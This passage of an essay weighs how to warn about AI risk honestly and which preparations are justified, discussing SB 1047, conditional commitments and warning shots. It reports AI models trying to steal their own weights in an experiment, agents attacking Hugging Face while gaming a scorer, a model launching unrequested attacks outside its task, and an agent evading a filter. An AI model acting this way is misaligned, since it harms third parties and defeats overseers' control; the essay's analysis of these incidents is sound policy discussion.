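The shout would be literally true, since there is a wolf of some kind, but it would mislead people about the wolf's size. A commenter objects that this uses words to get people to act or to show which side one is on, instead of to describe the world. The villagers would be right to trust such shepherds less. The commenter worries even more that the shepherds would gradually lose the ability to tell one another what they had really seen. Listeners can also combine an honest report with whatever else they know, while an exaggerated one makes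 their conclusions worse even if they never discover the exaggeration.

Another commenter thinks the analogy gets the scene wrong, because the villagers are raising the wolf cubs themselves. They show the cubs off at fairs and expect them to help with the sheep, and the popular worry is that shepherds will lose their jobs. A cry of "wolf" would mostly puzzle these villagers, who can already see the cubs. They need an explanation of what the cubs will become, which a louder warning wouldn't give them.

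One dispute shows how hard it can be to tell a fair warning from a false alarm. A Twitter account that publicises the dangers of AI announced that Anthropic had caught its model Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and that readers and everyone they loved might soon be dead. The behaviour came from an experiment researchers had set up to see what the model would do. One of them complained that the post implied they had caught the model trying to escape in the wild. A defender replied that the account had quoted the researchers almost word for word and that every short summary leaves out context. A critic compared the post to drugging a man until he became violent and then reporting only that he had tried to kill someone. The critic has the better argument, because readers needed the missing context to judge the danger.

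The experiments on false alarms tested warnings that were wrong by accident, so they do not directly show that exaggeration destroys trust. They do suggest that an exaggerator will have more false alarms to explain. Someone who believes the danger is 5 per cent a year but says 50 per cent will also lose credibility much faster as quiet years pass. If listeners later learn that the speaker never believed the higher figure, they will know that the speaker lied to them, as the boy in Aesop's fable lied to the villagers.

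### Whether hedged warnings move anybody

Some people who worry about AI think that honesty about uncertainty is dispensable. They argue that politicians do not respond to researchers' careful language, and that the public is unmoved by a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They accept that a confident warning may make technical experts trust its author somewhat less, but they think the public and officials matter more now.

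This argument conflates confidence that a catastrophe will happen with confidence that a law is needed. One person who makes it puts the chance of doom from superintelligence at about 90 per cent, so he can honestly give a confident warning, but the same words would be an exaggeration from someone who put the chance at 10 per cent. A person who is unsure that a catastrophe will happen can still be certain that a law is needed, and can say both plainly.

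The experiments mostly suggest that people do respond to probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants followed advice more when they also saw the probability of frost. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* tested the same question with a game in which players could pay to avoid the risk of a loss. Some players received only a recommendation, some only a probability, and some both. Recommendations alone worked better when the right choice was to carry on as usual, but probabilities alone were better at persuading players to take an unusual precaution. The paper's explanation is that a recommendation alone sounds certain, so players lose more faith in it after a false alarm. Giving players both kept most of the advantages of each.

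Confident language can also fail to make people act. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, recalls that as Hurricane Ike approached the American Gulf Coast in 2008, a warning told residents they faced "certain death" if they stayed. Forty per cent of the people under mandatory evacuation orders stayed anyway. Some may have had nowhere to go or no way to get there, so this is not a clean test of the wording.

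Some evidence supports those who distrust hedging. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk, and that they tend to underestimate rare events when they learn about them from repeated experience rather than from a description. A forecast of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction could therefore leave an audience unmoved even if the right response would be to act. The players in these experiments also made small private decisions repeatedly and soon saw the results. A probability that helps one person decide whether to salt a road may not unite enough voters to get a legislature to restrict a profitable industry.

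So the studies support giving a probability along with a definite request, at least when the probability is more than tiny. They do not show that this will produce political action quickly enough, and no experiment has shown that exaggeration would either. The supporter of confident warnings who puts doom at 90 per cent says he will accept the damage to his own reputation if he is wrong. But the public may then also stop listening to people who said 5 per cent.

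## Which preparations make sense before the danger can be observed

People who believe a warning about superintelligence still have to decide what to do. "Prepare now" could mean paying a boy to watch the sheep or keeping the flock indoors for good, and the second requires much stronger evidence. Some arguments about whether warnings are premature are really about which of these the speaker is asking for.

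### Five kinds of preparation

Watching is usually the cheapest kind of preparation. Researchers can test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and governments can make companies register large data centres or protect employees who report trouble. Research looks for ways to control systems that don't exist yet. A standby plan is prepared but left unused, like the shutdown mechanism that the AI Kill Switch Act would require. A triggered measure is a stronger precaution that begins only when someone makes an observation agreed in advance, called the trigger. An immediate restriction, such as a ban on training larger models, applies regardless of what anyone has observed.

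| Preparation | Evidence that justifies it | How easily people can reverse it | If the danger takes an unexpected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | A plausible danger | Very easily | Helps if the lookouts search widely |
| Research | A plausible danger and some prospect of results | Easily, though nobody can unpublish a discovery | General understanding may carry over, but a repair for one fault may not |
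| Standby plan | A plausible danger and a long lead time | Easily, until someone uses it | An off switch could help against many dangers |
| Triggered measure | Little to agree on it, much more to carry it out | Easily before the trigger, with difficulty afterwards | Fails if the danger doesn't set off the trigger |
| Immediate restriction | A substantial danger and good reason to expect the restriction to work | Easily in law, but nobody can recover the lost time | Covers many dangers at once, if developers obey |

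Testing AI for dangerous abilities can sometimes do damage itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their cybersecurity skills. Research can also backfire, because a method that makes AI easier to direct also makes it more profitable to build.

Watching AI is easier to reverse than restricting it, which is a reason to prefer watching. Reversibility is less useful for choosing between restricting AI and letting it proceed, because both can do permanent harm. A legislature can quickly repeal a ban, but it can't undo the harm caused by delaying new medicines. If development continues and people lose control of a superintelligence, they can't reverse that at all.

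*ai fragan vad gora* (2023) puts several of these measures in order. Governments would begin by registering large data centres and any training run above a certain size, such as 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in President Biden's executive order of that year. Later they would require further safeguards, "up to and including halting". They would restrict training once a model's projected abilities became dangerous enough to threaten human existence. Using projections matters because a model might be dangerous as soon as its training ends, but it also brings back the disagreement about forecasts that triggers are supposed to avoid.

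### Posting a lookout

In the quip attributed to Zvi Mowshowitz, someone objects to posting a lookout by saying "I don't see any wolves". Not seeing wolves is poor evidence that there are none if nobody is watching the pasture.

Astral Codex Ten argues that because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, it can be worth keeping a lookout and checking a tenth time after nine checks have found nothing. The lookout also has to be free to report weak signs of danger, without the fear of blame that Katja Grace describes in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*.

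But in the break-even rule, the share of the loss that a lookout averts depends on what the villagers do when he calls. If they have no dogs or fence and won't get up to help, even a very cheap lookout is a waste of money.

The quip is unfair to people who object to what comes with the lookout. Having a boy watch for wolves is a small burden on the village. But if the village also lets him fine any shepherd whose fence he thinks inadequate, the shepherds have reason to complain, even if they want to know when a wolf is coming.

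### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Californians argued over SB 1047, a bill that combined monitoring for danger with stronger legal powers. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by very large AI models. Both houses of the legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed would have covered a new model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than 100 million dollars. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of calculations. Commentators describe the threshold differently. Astral Codex Ten gives it as 10²⁵ calculations, while Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), mentions only the cost of 100 million dollars.

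SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations covered no existing model, as the researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out after reading the bill. A threshold ten times lower would probably have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale and which outside estimates put above 10²⁵. It is therefore hard to describe the bill as a false alarm about the AI of 2024.

Developers of the covered models would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a version of it and follow it. They would also have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths or certain kinds of damage of at least 500 million dollars. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, lists other provisions, including identity checks on the customers of data centres, protection for whistleblowers, a new regulator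 and a public computing centre. He calls the bill "sweeping" and rejects its supporters' description of it as light touch. Much of the bill consisted of watching and standby plans, but the liability and the regulator went beyond these.

Some opponents of SB 1047 thought it was too early. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), Ball calls the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asks readers to imagine the government applying "the same watchful eye" in the 1980s. The worry is that a law written early in a technology's life will lock in people's first guesses. *The Economist* called belief in an AI catastrophe "quasi-religious" and wanted laws against ordinary harms instead. Mike Knoop, an entrepreneur who doubted that AI was making progress towards general intelligence, stopped opposing the bill when he decided it would do nothing.

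A reader of *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill might have made useful models practically illegal, because so much existing software is insecure that a competent coding AI could easily do more than $500 million of damage if someone got around its safeguards. The reader thought it would be better to tell companies to improve their own security. This is a good objection to how the bill defined harm, and it would apply even if everyone agreed that superintelligence was close.

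Newsom agreed in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could create a "false sense of security" because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Mowshowitz didn't believe Newsom's stated reason. Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry, and a bill that covered small companies would have had a stronger one. Newsom was still right that size is a poor measure of danger, but if a rule based on size misses some dangerous models, that is a reason to extend it to cover them. A rule based on use would also miss some dangers. Mowshowitz points out that a capable general model can quickly be put to almost any use, and that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download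 loses all control over it.

The evidence on cost favours the bill, but less strongly than its supporters claimed. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), which discusses an earlier draft, argues that complying would cost a trivial amount compared with training a leading model. The article also argues that it was already possible to give reasonable assurance that every public model, including GPT-4, lacked hazardous abilities.

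Mowshowitz looked at share prices for signs that the bill would cost the industry money. On 17 September bettors cut the chance that it would become law from 46 to 20 per cent, but shares in Nvidia and the big technology companies hardly moved, either then or after the veto. He concludes that the bill can't have been a substantial threat to the industry. But if the bill would have reduced Nvidia's value by 2 per cent, a 26-point fall in its chances should have raised the share price by only about half a per cent, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. The prices are still evidence against predictions that the bill would ruin the industry.

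AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024) describes a four-page letter in which OpenAI opposed the bill, mainly because OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle the matter. OpenAI then supported another California bill, on labelling AI-generated content, so it didn't object to all state laws. After legislators accepted many of Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024), more than 120 employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, as did Hinton and Bengio.

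Anthropic had resisted letting the state punish a developer before any harm occurred. For most products, the threat of a later lawsuit is a reasonable way to make companies careful. It works badly for a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay, and it can't work for extinction, because no courts would remain. If the law is meant to prevent such harms, some of its duties have to apply before any harm occurs, even though critics can always call them premature at that stage.

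Other readers thought the bill did too little. One warned that companies could write protocols that sounded good but gave outsiders no information, and that officials might ignore a whistleblower because they lacked the time or knowledge to understand the complaint. In either case, people could be harmed despite the bill's safeguards, just as a village can lose sheep despite having a lookout.

"Premature" therefore poorly describes the duties to test, publish and report. They cost little compared with training, applied to no existing model, and needed only a plausible danger to justify them. The criticism is fairer when applied to the liability provisions, because courts would have had to decide what counts as reasonable care with a technology that its own makers barely understood. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety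 frameworks and report serious incidents. It keeps much of the earlier bill's monitoring for danger but drops several of its more contested powers.

### Conditional commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a way to prepare without first agreeing on when the danger will come. A developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must prevent users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model.

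People who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming can still support the same promise from a developer, if it takes effect only once an AI has a certain ability. Those who think superintelligence will never exist expect the promise never to take effect, and those who expect superintelligence in three years think it will take effect soon. The promise requires a test for the ability and someone to make sure that the developer keeps its word.

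The trigger must also go off early enough for the safeguards to be ready in time. Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous when it can do projects that take a person eight weeks, the length of project AI systems can manage doubles every four months, and the safeguards take a year to build. A year contains three doublings, so the trigger has to be the ability to do a one-week project. Critics will then point out, correctly, that a system that can do a week's work isn't dangerous.

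Whether waiting for a trigger is better than acting at once depends on how good the lookout is. Suppose that a precaution costs 1, that losing the flock costs 100, and that the precaution saves every sheep if it is in place in time. The lookout raises a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where there is no wolf. If the chance of a wolf is 5 per cent and the lookout spots a share s of wolves in time, the expected cost of waiting for his call is

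0.05s + 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05(1 − s) × 100

The first two terms are the cost of answering real and false alarms, and the last is the cost of the wolves he misses. Acting at once costs 1, so waiting is cheaper only if he spots more than about 83 per cent of wolves. The required share changes with the danger:

| Chance of a wolf | Share the lookout must spot for waiting to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
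| 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% |

If a village puts the danger at 1 per cent, it can rely on a half-blind boy as its lookout, but at 20 per cent it needs an almost perfect one. So people who agree that triggers are sensible in principle may disagree about whether to wait for them.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was among the best-known sets of conditional commitments. It included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

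One argument for Anthropic's policy change is that pausing alone does less good when competitors continue, because a less careful company may take the lead. Anthropic also made the change publicly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and breaking it when the time comes.

However, Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so the problem was foreseeable when it made the pledge. Anyone who had opposed stricter laws because the companies had promised to stop at the dangerous point lost that reason in February. The condition in the new policy is also least likely to hold when a pause is most needed, because companies in a close race are most tempted to neglect safety. A law or an agreement that also binds competitors would remove much of the excuse for not pausing.

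### The "Critical" designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra makes a better case for triggers. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and "Critical" is the highest. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The version that OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

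So OpenAI looked for the ability, acted while it was still uncertain, and applied a safeguard before the release. None of this required proof that Astra had hurt anyone. But OpenAI also wrote the levels, decided when its model had reached one, and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. The safeguards let it keep selling the model, so its good conduct here doesn't show that it would obey a trigger that required it to give up a product.

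Restricting who can use a model also helps only against criminals, not against a model that attacks someone without being asked. The attack on Hugging Face came from inside a test, where rules about customers made no difference. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes trials of an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these were simulations without the normal protections, we can't infer how often the released model would do this. The results do suggest that OpenAI needs triggers for what its models do unprompted as well as for what they can do.

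### Whether the danger will show itself in time

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption, behind every plan to wait, that the danger will be visible before it is too late. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue that a hostile superintelligence would be too capable to make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive must therefore come from a much weaker system, and people will be tempted to blame something particular to that system, such as a criminal user or a badly designed filter.

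They also doubt that the danger will grow visibly. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human didn't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. Each sign will look only slightly worse than the last. An AI that tries a little harder to escape won't be news, and people will already be used to such attempts when a later AI makes a slightly more competent one.

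Yudkowsky and Soares's last argument is that people can learn from an accident only if they nearly understand the machine. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA changed the spacecraft, and six of its next seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury is the poison. When a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the fault becomes rare, but they can't say what was wrong inside it.

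Barnett and colleagues hold the opposing view, that weaker systems will reveal the problems first. One argument for this view compares a takeover attempt to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The first AI to attempt a takeover may likewise be the one that most overestimated its chances, so it would probably fail where people could see it. But experienced bidders know about this mistake and bid less, and a sufficiently capable AI might also correct for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet that capable, since they misjudged even the scorer they were trying to fool.

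That attack partly supports both sides. People could survive and study the failure, and the outside investigators learned a good deal about its cause within weeks, so the comparison with alchemists is too harsh. But they learned this by reading what the agents wrote. They did not find the equivalent of the worn wire, which would be whatever in the training or the network led the agents to pursue a score even when that meant going outside their task. OpenAI can therefore repair that test and still have agents with the same fault.

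Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that nobody should count on a hostile superintelligence to give a warning. Useful warnings could still come before one exists, and they accept that some already have. Their stronger point is that a warning helps only people who are ready to use it.

Past shocks suggest that a warning may not lead governments to reduce the danger. After COVID-19, many experts thought it possible that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, yet according to Yudkowsky and Soares, research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans tried to go faster. Congress put large sums into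 education, and the National Science Foundation's budget tripled within two years. A warning shot from AI could likewise lead governments to try to win the race instead of slowing it.

These examples are a strong argument for standby plans. Officials who have to act in the weeks after a disaster will mostly use proposals they already have. If those include a tested way to shut down a system and a draft agreement with China, the warning may do some good.

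### The response to the incidents of 2026

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to the signs so far as "a collective shrug". The companies did more than shrug after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Stopping the tests was sensible because they were causing the damage, but it also meant less observation of the models for a while.

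The measures did not prevent another incident. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a product is expensive, so the shelved release is better evidence of a company acting on a warning than the restrictions on Astra were.

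Governments did less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The AI Kill Switch Act was still a proposal.

So people do act on warnings, at least when the harm is real, the victim is a well-known company and the developer can respond alone. The companies chose how long to pause and what would count as safe enough to resume, much as Anthropic had chosen in February to change its pledge. The pauses will have worked as triggers should if the companies resume because their safeguards have passed a test that outsiders can check, but not if they resume because a competitor is catching up, with the safeguards still not fixed.
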